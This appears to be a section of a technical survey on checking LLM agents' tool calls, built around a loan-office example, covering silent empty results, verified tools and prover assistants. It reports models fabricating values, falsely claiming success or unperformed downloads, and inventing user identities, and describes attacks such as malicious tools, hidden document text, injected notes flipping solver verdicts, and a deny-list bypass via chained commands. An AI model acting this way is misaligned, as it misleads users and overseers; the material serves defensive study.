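| Approach | What the check or proof guarantees | What the office has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The set of permitted calls never grows without approval | The first policy, whoever approves changes, the solver and the program that applies the rules |
| Meijer's proposal | Every path through the workflow obeys the written policy | The policy, the verifier and the stated behaviour of each tool |
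| ELBA | Model-written programs have the properties that the type system guarantees | The library and its types, Haskell's compiler and the safe subset of the language |
| Containment verification | No action by the model can cause an effect that the policy forbids | The policy, Dafny and its compiler, and the match between the proof's effects and real ones |

All four also depend on the agent having no other way to reach the outside world. If the model can run commands that bypass the check, proving the check correct does not protect against those commands.

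### Who writes the policy

Every row of the table relies on rules that somebody has to write. A person can write them for three tools, but can hardly do so for every request to an agent with hundreds. Shi and colleagues found that several models could write Progent's policies well enough to keep successful attacks on AgentDojo below 5%. On a second benchmark, handwritten rules stopped every attack, but 3.9% succeeded against rules written by a model, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones. A misleading description can therefore deceive the model that writes the policy as well as the model that chooses the tools.

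A model can also write a rule that sounds right but forbids nothing. Moon and Varshney had Claude models produce specifications and proofs for two small agents. One agent searched documents, but the template for its safety rules had no fields for that. When the model could read the agent's code, it left the nearest matching field empty. The rule then applied to an empty list, so it was always true. In the loan office, "every letter in the log went to a late borrower" would also be true if the software never wrote to the log.

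Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three more checks, including one meant to catch empty rules. When the model had to write the safety rule without seeing the code, it adapted the template's fields and the rule kept its meaning. That comparison included only four runs. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

People make mistakes with policies too, especially when a tool accepts free text. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a March 2026 bug in Claude Code, which checked commands against a list of forbidden ones. When a line contained several commands, the program checked only the first, so a forbidden command could get past the check if it followed a harmless one.

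The loan office can avoid most of this by keeping its tools narrow. A rule about loan numbers and a few standard texts takes a few lines, and the officer can read them all. Progent also supports fixed rules that no model-written policy can override. The office could write its own limits as fixed rules and let a model tighten them for each request. A bad policy from the model might then block a legitimate letter or fail to narrow the choice, but it couldn't permit a letter that the office had forbidden.

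## Empty and misleading tool results, 2026

Limits on side effects don't prevent a tool that only reads, such as find_loans, from returning something misleading. Suppose the loan officer asks, "Is anyone late this month?" The database stores late loans under the status "past_due", but the schema declares status only as a string, and the model generates this call:

```json
{
  "name": "find_loans",
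  "arguments": { "borrower": "any", "status": "overdue" }
}
```

Forty borrowers are late, but the tool returns an empty list with a success status. The assistant tells the officer that nobody is late, and none of the 40 borrowers will get a reminder.

An empty result that hides a misunderstood question is a silent null. Proving find_loans correct wouldn't prevent it. The natural postcondition says that the tool returns exactly the records whose status equals the argument s:

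find_loans(s) = { r ∈ records : r.status = s }

No record has the status "overdue", so the empty list is correct and the theorem holds. The model made one mistake before the code ran and another after. It translated "late" into "overdue", a word the database doesn't use, and then took the empty list to mean that nobody is late.

### Four results that look like success

A success status can accompany at least four different outcomes.

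| What happened | In the loan office | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| No match | The model sends "past_due" on a day when nobody is late | An empty list, which is the right answer |
| Query not understood | The model sends "overdue" | An empty list, although 40 borrowers are late |
| Filter dropped | The model calls the parameter "loan_status" and the tool ignores it | All 500 loans |
| Request weakened | The officer asks for loans in default, but the description mentions only "current" and "past_due", so the model sends "past_due" | 40 loans, although only 6 are in default |

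The first two results are identical, so the model can't tell them apart by reading them. The last two are even easier to miss, because a long list of real loans looks like an answer. Missing arguments can cause similar trouble, for example when a default value sends a question to the wrong prover.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports two of these errors in one commercial service that searches for people by job and employer. A search for "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" returned nobody. When the call gave the range as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no limit on company size. All of these calls returned a success status.

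### A test with three calls

A single response doesn't show whether the service understood the query, so Li and colleagues compare three:

- C is a basic call without the parameter they want to test.
- A is the same call with a valid value for that parameter.
- B is the same call with an altered value, such as a synonym or a different date format.

Each result has a signature, sig, made up of the number of rows and the identity of the first five. If the service rejects B, it has reported the error. If sig(B) = sig(A), it interpreted the altered value correctly. If B is empty and A isn't, it failed to interpret the value and returned no error. If sig(B) = sig(C), it dropped the filter. Any other result means it interpreted the value as something else.

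In the loan office, C returns 500 loans and A, with "past_due", returns 40. If B, with "overdue", also returns 40, the tool treats the two words as synonyms. If B returns none, the tool doesn't recognize "overdue", and if it returns 500, the tool ignored the word. The test can't detect a weakened request, because whether a request was weakened depends on what the user wanted.

Li and colleagues ran this test with 219 altered values on services from 27 vendors. They excluded calls in which the service interpreted the altered value correctly. Among the rest, the outcome depended heavily on how the vendor had published the parameter's rule. All 111 calls returned an explicit error when the rule was in the schema in a form that software can check, but 44 of 61 calls failed silently when it was only in the written description.

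The perfect score mostly shows that schema checks work. The calls went through Monid, a platform that gives access to many vendors' services and checks each call against the published schema. Monid rejected 110 of the 111 calls before they reached a vendor. The 44 silent failures, however, do show how vendors behave. The authors disclose that they are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid, and the result makes a platform with such a check look useful. They published an identifier for every call so others can retrieve the results.

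The true rate of silent failure may be higher. Li and colleagues left out 42 parameters for which even a valid value changed nothing, and some services may ignore those parameters altogether. But the sample included only cheap, read-only services available through Monid, so 44 of 61 isn't an estimate for services in general.

### Silent failures in scientific databases

Evidence from outside Monid also suggests the problem is common. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports the results of sending slightly wrong filter names to 15 public research services. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. In the worst case, ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

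In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 scientific databases through ToolUniverse, which connects them to AI agents. Their agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In 198 test cases, they confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrapper code that connects those interfaces to the agent. Missing fields and records were the most common problem.

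Two failures involved ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical studies. In the first, a trial had no results, which the website shows as "No Results Posted", but the tool returned a success status and an empty list of outcomes. In the second, a user asked for studies with "FDAAA 801 violations", meaning breaches of a US law on reporting trial results. The agent made the same mistake as in the loan office's "overdue" example: it searched for the whole phrase and found nothing, because the correct search term was just "FDAAA 801".

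The 91 failures don't give a failure rate, because Singh and colleagues wrote the test cases to check for faults they already suspected. But they show that a developer can introduce a silent failure by writing a wrapper that leaves out a field, without touching the database or the model.

### What the user hears

Li and colleagues also tested how twelve language models use such services. The models included Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large, Amazon Nova Pro, Llama 3.3, and models from Google and Anthropic. One tool had a parameter for a person's department, and its description gave only one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models sent a term the service didn't recognise.

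The researchers had chosen tasks for which the obvious word wasn't on the vendor's list. That figure therefore shows that no model could guess an unusual vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary requests involve one. When the description listed all the permitted terms, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

In 94 conversations, the model's last search came back empty. Another model then classified the answers given to the user:

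| Outcome | Share of the 94 conversations |
|---|---|
| The model said that no such people existed | 41% |
| It said so without any caveat | 28% |
| It invented a figure | 12% |
| It tried another search term before answering | 12% |
| It found the right term | 0% |

When asked how many people work in engineering at US companies, one model answered that there were none. Most answers included a caveat, but this doesn't help the officer much, because the officer has even less information than the model about how the database stores late loans.

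Retrying didn't work because the models tried synonyms. In one conversation, a model looking for information security staff tried "information security", then "security", then "infosec", but the service filed these people under "it". Another model, after getting an empty result with no error, dropped the filter and got an unfiltered list of 42,619,384 people.

When a filtered search returns nothing, Li and colleagues recommend repeating it without the filter. This can expose some errors, but it wouldn't answer the loan officer's question, because the unfiltered search would return 500 loans whether nobody was late or the tool didn't recognize "overdue" as a valid value. The model needs a value known to be valid, as in call A, or a list of all the permitted values.

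### Failures with and without an error message

Models report a tool's failure much more honestly when the tool returns an error message. The fabrication study by Sethi and colleagues (September 2026) has 1,024 test items, each with an unusable tool result, in 16 fictional settings such as banking and hospital records. The main analysis uses the 688 items in which the tool is supposed to provide the requested value.

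The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions were to base its answer on the value the tool returned, as a company's instructions might be. The table shows how often it stated a value without support or gave a false reason for not having one.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A server error or timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| A result cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
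| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A result without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Garbled characters | OK | 23.3% |
| The word "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |

The overall rate of 14.10% averages over equal numbers of eight kinds of failure, so the rate in a real system would depend on its mix of failures. Three smaller or open-weight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, showed the same general pattern. All four models are old by late 2026, and the tools were simulated.

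Plain empty results caused dishonest answers only 8.1% of the time, far below the 41% rate of false denials in the *SilentProbe* conversations. The models differed, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Sethi and colleagues asked for single values, such as the balance of a named account, and an empty result is clearly not a balance. But an empty list looks like a valid answer to a question such as "Is anyone late?"

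In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) studied failures in the middle of longer tasks. The study tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and standard versions of Qwen3. In most of the 1,920 trials, the test software introduced one fault. Some faults were loud, such as a timeout with an error message. The quiet fault kept the result's format but changed its content, for instance by altering a number by 20% to 60%.

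The models treated 91.3% of loud faults as a problem, but only 58.8% of quiet ones. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. The thinking versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard versions of the same models. Kraishan also instructed the two Claude models to check each result, which made no clear difference.

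Kraishan's quiet faults weren't empty results, so the figures don't apply directly to find_loans. They are more relevant to a dropped filter, which also gives the model a plausible result. A list of 500 late loans should look odd if the model has been given the office's total of 500 loans, but it often won't have that information.

### Permitted values in the schema

The simplest remedy for the loan office is to list the permitted values:

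```json
"status": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["current", "past_due", "in_default", "closed"]
}
```

The model then has the right word before it makes the call, and software can reject "overdue" if the model sends it anyway. When Li and colleagues made this change to the department parameter, silent failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The models sent a value outside such lists in only 3 of 395 calls. When that happens, the error message can name the permitted values so the model doesn't have to guess.

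A permitted value can still be wrong. The department terms that Li and colleagues recovered included "it", "product" and "research", but nothing for engineering, so a model searching for engineers had to use another department. The three-call test can't detect this substitution. The 0 of 89 result shows that the searches stopped failing silently, but they may still have returned the wrong people.

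An incomplete list of accepted values can also lead models to send the wrong one. One car-sales service described its condition parameter as "used or new", although it also accepted "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" all 23 times and got plausible but wrong results. Adding the full list to the schema fixed this. The loan office should generate its list from the database instead of typing it from memory. It should also define each value in a sentence, so that the model doesn't confuse "past_due" with "in_default".

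Lists of allowed values don't suit fields such as a borrower's name, which could be almost anything, and they can't check a filter inside a longer text. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real services. The agents reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time without protection and 28.6% of the time when a strict schema controlled their calls. With this and similar checks, most of the remaining errors came from services that take all their filters in one search string.

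### A required status word

An office that can't change a tool can change the model's instructions. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin each answer with the line "retrieval_status: OK", or "retrieval_status: FAILED" if the tool hadn't returned a usable value. They call this a single sentence, although the full instruction is a short paragraph. The instruction reduced dishonest answers from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%).

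Naming the failure seems to matter more than asking the model to check for it. An instruction to verify the result, without a status word, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues suggest that without the status word, a model has instructions to answer and no approved alternative. The status line also helped, though less, with the standard instructions of three popular agent frameworks. With CrewAI's instructions, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

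Ordinary software can also read the line and hold back any answer marked FAILED. Models that wrote FAILED were almost always honest in the rest of the answer, but they fabricated values almost half the time when they omitted the line, so a missing line is also a useful warning.

The exact instruction tells the model to choose FAILED for any empty result, so the loan office's assistant would report a failure on a day when nobody is late. The benchmark couldn't reveal this problem because every result in it was unusable. If the office allowed OK for empty lists, "overdue" would pass as OK again. A status word can make a model report a visible failure, but it can't show whether the database interpreted the question correctly.

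### Warnings that models ignore

More evidence about the result may help, but only if something acts on it. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a program that sends extra queries to check a count. If N is the number of records a service returns, then for any single yes-or-no filter F,

N(F) + N(not F) = N(all).

If 40 of the 500 loans are past due, the check gives 40 + 460 = 500. If the service ignores the filter, the check gives 500 + 500 = 1,000, which is twice the number of loans. But the check wouldn't catch "overdue" in the loan office, because a database that doesn't use the word would give 0 + 500 = 500. The three-call test would catch this error because it compares the unknown word with a valid one.

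Dip and colleagues tested what models do when the check fails. They had seven open-weight models, including Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B and Nemotron 3 Ultra, answer questions about a catalogue with deliberate silent faults.

| What happened after a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The software warned the model | 70.1% |
| It warned the model, which was allowed to say that the count couldn't be determined | 18.2% |
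| It withheld the count and accepted only checked ones | 1.7% |

The models often mentioned the warning but reported the number anyway. Allowing them to give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the model. Newer models also needed protection. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna gave wrong counts 59.0% to 89.4% of the time without it, and 0% to 1.4% of the time when the software withheld failed counts.

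SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. When there was a fault, the share of correct answers from the open-weight models also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check was less effective against six kinds of fault that the researchers added after finishing its design, reducing wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Still, the comparison gives the loan office a good reason to let software act on a failed check instead of leaving the decision to the model.

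A second model isn't an adequate substitute for such checks. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani studied agents in simulated customer service. In 45% to 48% of the airline and retail tasks they failed, the agents claimed success. Five models judging the agents' work missed most of these false claims because they were swayed by confident closing words. In the loan office, a judge that reads only "Nobody is late this month" has even less evidence.

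### Four kinds of result

The office can also change what find_loans returns. Instead of a list that may be empty, the tool could return a value with four distinct cases:

```haskell
data LoanResult
  = Found [Loan] Int               -- loans shown, total that match
  | NoMatch Status Int             -- status searched for, loans checked
  | NotUnderstood String [Status]  -- rejected word, permitted values
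  | Failed Reason                  -- the search did not finish
```

The specification can now define when each case may occur. For example, the tool may return NoMatch s n only if s is a permitted status, the tool has checked all n loans, and none of them has status s. A proof would rule out the error at the start of this section, because "overdue" would have to produce NotUnderstood. The proof would not show that the database is complete or up to date, or that "past_due" is what the officer means by "late".

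Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a similar set of labels for business agents: resolved, empty match, lookup error and stale. Under this design, software may never turn an empty match or an error into a default such as zero. An empty match counts as proof of absence only if the people responsible have decided that the source covers everything it should. This is a sensible addition for the loan office, where a late payment might still be in yesterday's bank file. Song offers a design and worked examples but no controlled experiment.

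The *GroundEval* test (2026) applies a similar standard to how an agent searches. If an agent is asked whether anyone wrote a report after an incident, it gets little credit for correctly answering "no" unless it has looked in all the expected places.

Researchers have mostly tested the parts of such a result type separately. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for including the total in Found. The researchers asked models to carry out an irreversible action on one record, such as cancelling a reservation for Sophia Silva, when two records matched. When the tool showed only the first match, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra acted on it in 93% to 100% of runs. When the result also included the total number of matches, they looked at the second record and never acted. Without a total, the loan office's assistant could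 easily send a notice to the wrong Ms Hale.

Older models needed more help. 36 earlier models still acted in 54% of runs when the tool gave the total but showed only one record, and in 20% when it showed both records. For these models, Found should list all the matches whenever the list is short.

The wording of NotUnderstood and Failed matters too, because a label by itself may achieve very little. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, gave models a search tool that could report finding nothing reliable, and asked them questions that its collection couldn't answer. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 25.3% of the time when the tool returned a bare code word, the same rate as when it returned an empty list. Adding a short explanation raised the rate to 34.2%, and also suggesting another query or the answer "unknown" raised it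 to 69.6%.

The explanation had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which declined only 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% when the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. They answered from memory and were right 39% of the time. This was often a reasonable choice because the questions were about general knowledge. But a model can't answer from memory when asked which of a lender's customers are late on their payments, so it isn't safe to assume that a stronger model will act on a tool's report of failure.

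A useful failure message also gives the model a next step. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports that warnings that named other tools raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In separate tests, the gain disappeared when the warnings no longer named the tools. Similarly, the permitted values in NotUnderstood let the model correct "overdue" to "past_due" in one step.

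A model can misreport even a clear result. Soni's *ToolFailBench* tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks and counted errors such as ignoring a tool's result or making one up. The best model used its tools properly 86.33% of the time. For a simple question, ordinary code could write the answer instead. It could turn `NoMatch past_due 500` into "None of the 500 loans in the database is marked past due", which would also show the officer which status the model had searched for. The office could do this for common questions and leave more complicated summaries to the model.

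### Causing a false "nothing found" on purpose

A borrower who is behind on payments would benefit if the assistant reported that nobody was late. The evidence that an attacker could cause such a report is mostly indirect.

An attacker can most easily return misleading results by running one of the tools. *ETDI* gives the hypothetical example of a fake document scanner that steals a file and reports that it contains no personal data. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) presents a more detailed attack. An agent has to list the doors that Emma may open, and a malicious tool gives it John's pass key instead of hers. The next query runs without an error and returns John's doors. In the loan office, an outside tool that looks up borrower numbers could return the number of a different borrower who pays on time. A verified find_loans would then correctly report that this person has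 no late loans.

Checks that rely on the service's own answers can't detect false answers that are consistent with each other. Dip and colleagues say that a service giving such answers would pass SilentGuard's count check. The office can avoid this risk by running find_loans itself on its own database.

An attacker who only supplies documents may be able to hide information from a language model. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that places important text in a footer or another part of a document that some extraction programs skip. A person sees the text, but the model never receives it. If that text contains a loan agreement's exceptions or extra conditions, the assistant could report that there are none.

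Planted text can also change what a model concludes from evidence it does receive. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) showed that text on a seized device could change the conclusion a model reported to investigators. Such attacks don't always work. The paper cites a study in which false claims planted in code comments had no significant effect on eight code-reviewing models.

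A borrower's note might likewise persuade the model to search for "overdue" instead of "past_due". This is an inference, since none of these papers tested it. The attack would need no new tool and no side effect. A schema that lists the permitted values would block "overdue" but not "in_default", a valid status that might match only a few loans and leave out the rest. A planner that chooses the status before it sees any notes, as in CaMeL, would prevent this attack, though a note could still distort a summary.

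## Language models in front of provers: valid proofs of the wrong statement, 2026

When the loan office's model searches for the wrong status, find_loans returns a correct answer to the wrong question. In systems that produce a new proof for each request, the same mistake can yield a valid proof of the wrong statement. The fullest measurements come from *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, a November 2026 study of a language model that operates software for proving facts about clinical trials.

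### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation on private data was correct without revealing the data. The owner of the data first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the data without disclosing them. In simplified form, a proof about a statistical test T then establishes that

there is a dataset w with Commit(w) = c and T(w) = y,

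where c is the published commitment and y is the published result. Anyone can check the proof against T, c and y, while w stays secret.

The choice of T is part of the statement. CoSMeTIC, the proof system in the study, has a separate prover for each of three analyses. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test checks whether two sets of measurements, such as those of treated and untreated patients, could follow the same distribution. The likelihood-ratio test (LRT) compares how well two statistical models fit the data. The third analysis measures the accuracy of a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome.

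Suppose a trial participant asks for proof that their data went into the LRT, and the model picks the KS prover. The participant gets a valid proof about the KS test, which passes verification because it covers the computation that ran, not the participant's request. The study describes this as a risk of the design but didn't observe it. In its experiments, requests went to the wrong prover when users asked about proofs they had already requested.

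### Eight tools and five configurations

The assistant has eight tools, including ones that start a proof, check its status, download it and verify it. The researchers wrote 82 queries, from "Prove my data is in KS" to requests that no tool can fulfil, such as emailing the results. They set aside seven queries for a separate test of verification and ran the other 75 five times each on three open-weight models. The five configurations differ mainly in how much the server corrects the model's arguments. The table shows the share of queries completed.

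| Configuration | Qwen 3 32B | Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model sees the conversation history, and the server corrects little | 70.2% | 65.1% | 54.9% |
| A*: as A, but the prompt contains the user's identity and the server fills in missing job numbers | 88.5% | 81.2% | 66.1% |
| B: no history; the server supplies the identity and missing job numbers | 84.5% | 79.7% | 69.3% |
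| C: as B, and the server looks up which prover has the job | 90.3% | 80.5% | 68.1% |
| D: as C, but fixed templates replace most of the model's wording | 93.0% | 88.4% | 78.1% |

Qwen's improvement came almost entirely from queries that require a login, where completion rose from 47.5% to 93.0%. Completion on the other queries stayed at about 93%. Qwen didn't get better at choosing tools, with 86% to 89% of its first calls correct in configurations A to D.

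In configuration A, the tools required the model to supply the user's identity, which did not appear in the conversation. Qwen left the identity out of 300 calls and made one up in 20. Those 20 calls failed because no such users existed, but an invented identity that matched a real account could have tied a proof to someone else's data. From configuration B on, the server deletes any identity the model sends and inserts the logged-in user's.

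The comparison is slightly unfair to configuration A, which had no finished sample job for users to ask about. Without the 21 queries that needed one, Qwen's completion rate still rose from 65.2% to 88.3%. A bigger weakness is that the completion score depends on keywords in the reply. By that score, Mistral completed a full sequence of proving, checking, downloading and verifying in five runs out of five, even though it never requested a download. Judged by tool calls, Qwen completed the sequence in all five runs in configurations C and D, and Mistral in none.

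### A default that leads to the wrong prover

Each of CoSMeTIC's provers has its own network address and knows only about its own jobs. The status tool therefore needs to know the type of proof, but users rarely mention it when they type "Check my status". In outline, the tool in configuration B looked like this:

```python
def check_status(job_id=None, proof_type="logistic_accuracy"):
    ...
```

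When the model left out the type, the tool queried the logistic-regression prover about a job that was running on another prover. The logistic-regression prover correctly reported the job as unknown.

This happened in 267 status checks across the three main models and Qwen 2.5 72B. In 252 of them, the model stopped after that one call and answered the user. In 102 of those answers it denied that the job existed, in 80 it said the job number was invalid or not found, and in 70 it mentioned only a vague problem. Only Qwen 3 32B tried again, in the remaining 15 checks.

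None of the 252 replies claimed success, which fits the earlier finding that models report failures honestly when a tool returns an error. But honesty didn't help the user, because the error message was true of only one prover and the model presented it in the 102 denials as a fact about the whole system. A user who believes that a job doesn't exist may order the same proof again, and nobody can withdraw a proof that someone has already shared.

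In configuration C, the server stores each job's type and fills it in when the model omits it. This cut the number of wrong-prover errors caused by missing types from 198 to zero in the three main models. For Qwen, it also reduced the average number of calls per status question from 1.44 to 1.00 and the waiting time from 16.6 to 12.4 seconds.

The verification tool avoided the problem even in configuration B, because it had no default type. When Qwen left out the type, the tool returned an error stating that one was required. None of Qwen's 24 verification calls reached the wrong prover, but only four passed. In those cases, Qwen had looked up the type after the first error and called the tool again.

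### Completing, overriding and rejecting arguments

A server can respond to a doubtful argument in three ways:

| Response | What the server does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Completing | Fills in a value the model left out | The model sends a wrong value, or the server fills in a guess |
| Overriding | Replaces the model's value with one from its own records | The server looks up the wrong record, or has none |
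| Rejecting | Returns an error that explains what is missing or wrong | The model gives up, or invents a value to satisfy the tool |

Configuration B filled in a missing type with a default, which was only a guess. Configuration C fills it in from the server's records, which is much safer, but it still can't correct a wrong value. In five test queries, the user named the LRT although the job was a KS proof, and the server passed the wrong type on.

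The download and verification tools in configuration C instead override the type the model supplies, so a wrong type does no harm. But they find the correct type by looking up the job number, which also comes from the model. Llama supplied the made-up job number 12345 in 75 download calls, all of which failed. The server had no record under that number, and because the model had supplied one, the server didn't fall back on the user's latest job. The study recommends first checking that a job number belongs to the current user's session.

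None of these methods helps if the model doesn't call the tool. When users asked to download a proof as part of a longer task, Mistral asked them for the job number in all 10 cases, although the server would have filled it in.

The loan office can use all three. If the officer has L-1187 open and asks about "this loan", the server should override any other loan number. It can fill in the current month when a request for late loans omits it. If the rate is missing, the server has nothing to fill in, so the tool should reject the call and let the model request the rate. If the officer has just opened a second loan but still means the first, a server that fills in the latest item will return correct figures for the wrong loan and raise no error.

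### Labels that vouch for a call

The proof assistant's server adds a label to every reply, and the model can't change that label. In the experiments, the label read "Backed by CoSMeTIC prover" whenever the reply followed a tool call of any kind, but a user would naturally read it as support for the answer. All 252 mistaken replies carried it, including the 102 that said a real job didn't exist.

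The final release adds stronger labels for successful verifications and confirmed commitments, but it still puts "Backed by CoSMeTIC prover" on other tool-based replies even when the call failed. The study recommends basing labels on the outcome of the call, which software could easily do.

The opposite label, "Not backed by CoSMeTIC prover", worked well. In seven replies, Llama or Mistral claimed to have downloaded a proof or resubmitted a job without calling any tool. The keyword score counted five of these as completed, but the label flagged all seven. All seven occurred in configuration A*, in conversations where an earlier request had succeeded, so the models may have been imitating the earlier replies, though seven cases are too few to establish that.

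Such a label would be just as useful in systems that hand logical questions to a solver. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from real confidentiality agreements into logic, then classify a claim about each clause by running the Z3 solver. All five models sometimes gave a solver-style verdict without running anything.

All five models scored higher when they gave the verdict themselves than when software ran Z3 on the same formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right 83.0% of the time without the solver and 74.5% with it. The solver accepts a conclusion only if the formulas contain every assumption the conclusion needs, whereas the models supplied missing assumptions themselves. For instance, a clause may cover information disclosed in any form without stating that speech is a form of disclosure. A lawyer might welcome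 the model's answer, but it shouldn't be labeled in a way that implies a proof, because there is none.

A more informative label for the loan office would show the call itself, such as "monthly_payment(10000, 0.06, 12) returned 860.66". The officer could then spot a rate entered as 0.6 instead of 0.06, an error that the label "formally verified" would hide.

### When an attacker changes the reported verdict

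The study of the proof assistant assumes that the model makes mistakes but that nobody attacks it. It explicitly excludes prompt injection and false tool responses. Its completion rates therefore don't measure how the assistant would handle a hostile message in a tool's output.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested part of what it leaves out: whether injected text can change a correct verdict when the model reports it. To find out whether a property always holds, software asks a solver for a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", there is none. The right conclusion then follows from the verdict by a fixed rule:

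ρ(unsatisfiable) = the property holds

ρ(satisfiable) = the property fails

Huang and Deng used small formulas whose verdicts they could check independently. They gave five open-weight models the correct verdict along with text from an attacker. The attacker might claim, for example, that the verdict came from an outdated version of the formula and that the real answer was the opposite.

The models almost always reported the result correctly when there was no attack, but under attack they gave the opposite conclusion 61% of the time. The rate ranged from 28% for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. A note that contained no command was among the most effective attacks, succeeding 71% of the time. In more than half of the successful attacks, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a monitor that compared only the verdicts would have missed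 them.

A prompt that warned the models about untrusted text reduced the rate to 14%, but an attack written to counter the warning raised it to 43%. These are small models, and the newest commercial ones follow injected instructions far less often, so their rates are probably much lower. The remedy for any model is to have ordinary code apply ρ and print the conclusion. Injected text then can't change the conclusion, which is as reliable as the formula.

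Similarly, configuration D of the proof assistant uses templates for most replies that follow a tool call. Even without an attacker, it completed a larger share of queries than configuration C, by 2.7 percentage points with Qwen, 7.9 with Mistral and 10.0 with Llama.

### Formal statements that mean something else

The proof assistant's model chooses among three fixed analyses. In other systems, the model writes the formal statement itself, which leaves far more room for error. Suppose a developer asks a model to write the postcondition of monthly_payment. The balance should reach zero after the last month, Bₙ = 0, but the model writes

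Bₙ ≤ 0.

Every payment larger than the right one also satisfies this reasonable-looking condition, because the borrower still owes nothing at the end. A function that returned 1,128.25 for the loan of 10,000 at 6% would pass verification, although the right payment is 860.66.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such mistakes. Let R be the set of input-output pairs allowed by the English description and F the set allowed by the formal specification. The specification is faithful if F = R. A wrong program can pass verification if F contains a pair outside R, as with Bₙ ≤ 0, and a correct program can fail if F is missing a pair in R.

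Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and asked for a precondition and a postcondition for each. They ran each specification on concrete cases to see which ones it accepted. Many of the cases came from contestants' attempts to break each other's programs, and these attempts tend to target overlooked details. The table shows the share of specifications that passed every test and the share that passed when the tests included only valid inputs and correct outputs.

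| Model | All tests | Only cases the specification should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Three open-weight models | 21.5% to 25.5% | 24.8% to 31.8% |

The difference between the columns comes from specifications that accept everything they should but also something they should not. A developer who tested them only on correct examples would not find the fault. GPT-5.3-Codex produced such specifications for nearly one problem in five.

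Some failures are harmless because the specification doesn't compile, which was common with the open-weight models. But at least 191 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 581 specifications, about a third, compiled but were wrong. Misunderstanding the problem doesn't seem to be the main cause, because when asked for an ordinary program, the model solved 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. The six models all date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

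Translating a problem for a solver carries the same risk. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three models express 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems as constraints for one widely used solver, then ran the results on 4,577 instances. Depending on the model and the language it wrote in, 7.5% to 16.1% of the returned solutions failed an independent check. The solver is reliable, so most of these errors probably came from the constraints. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models, for a faster Python program raised its share of wrong solutions from 16.1% to 32.2%, partly because models added limits that they hadn't shown to be valid.

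### Proofs with invented assumptions

A proof checker also accepts whatever assumptions, or axioms, come with the statement. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate the premises of 303 English logic puzzles into Lean axioms and prove or refute a conclusion for each. When the models wrote everything in one step, 87% to 99% of their files compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no sign that the models systematically distorted the translation to get a proof accepted.

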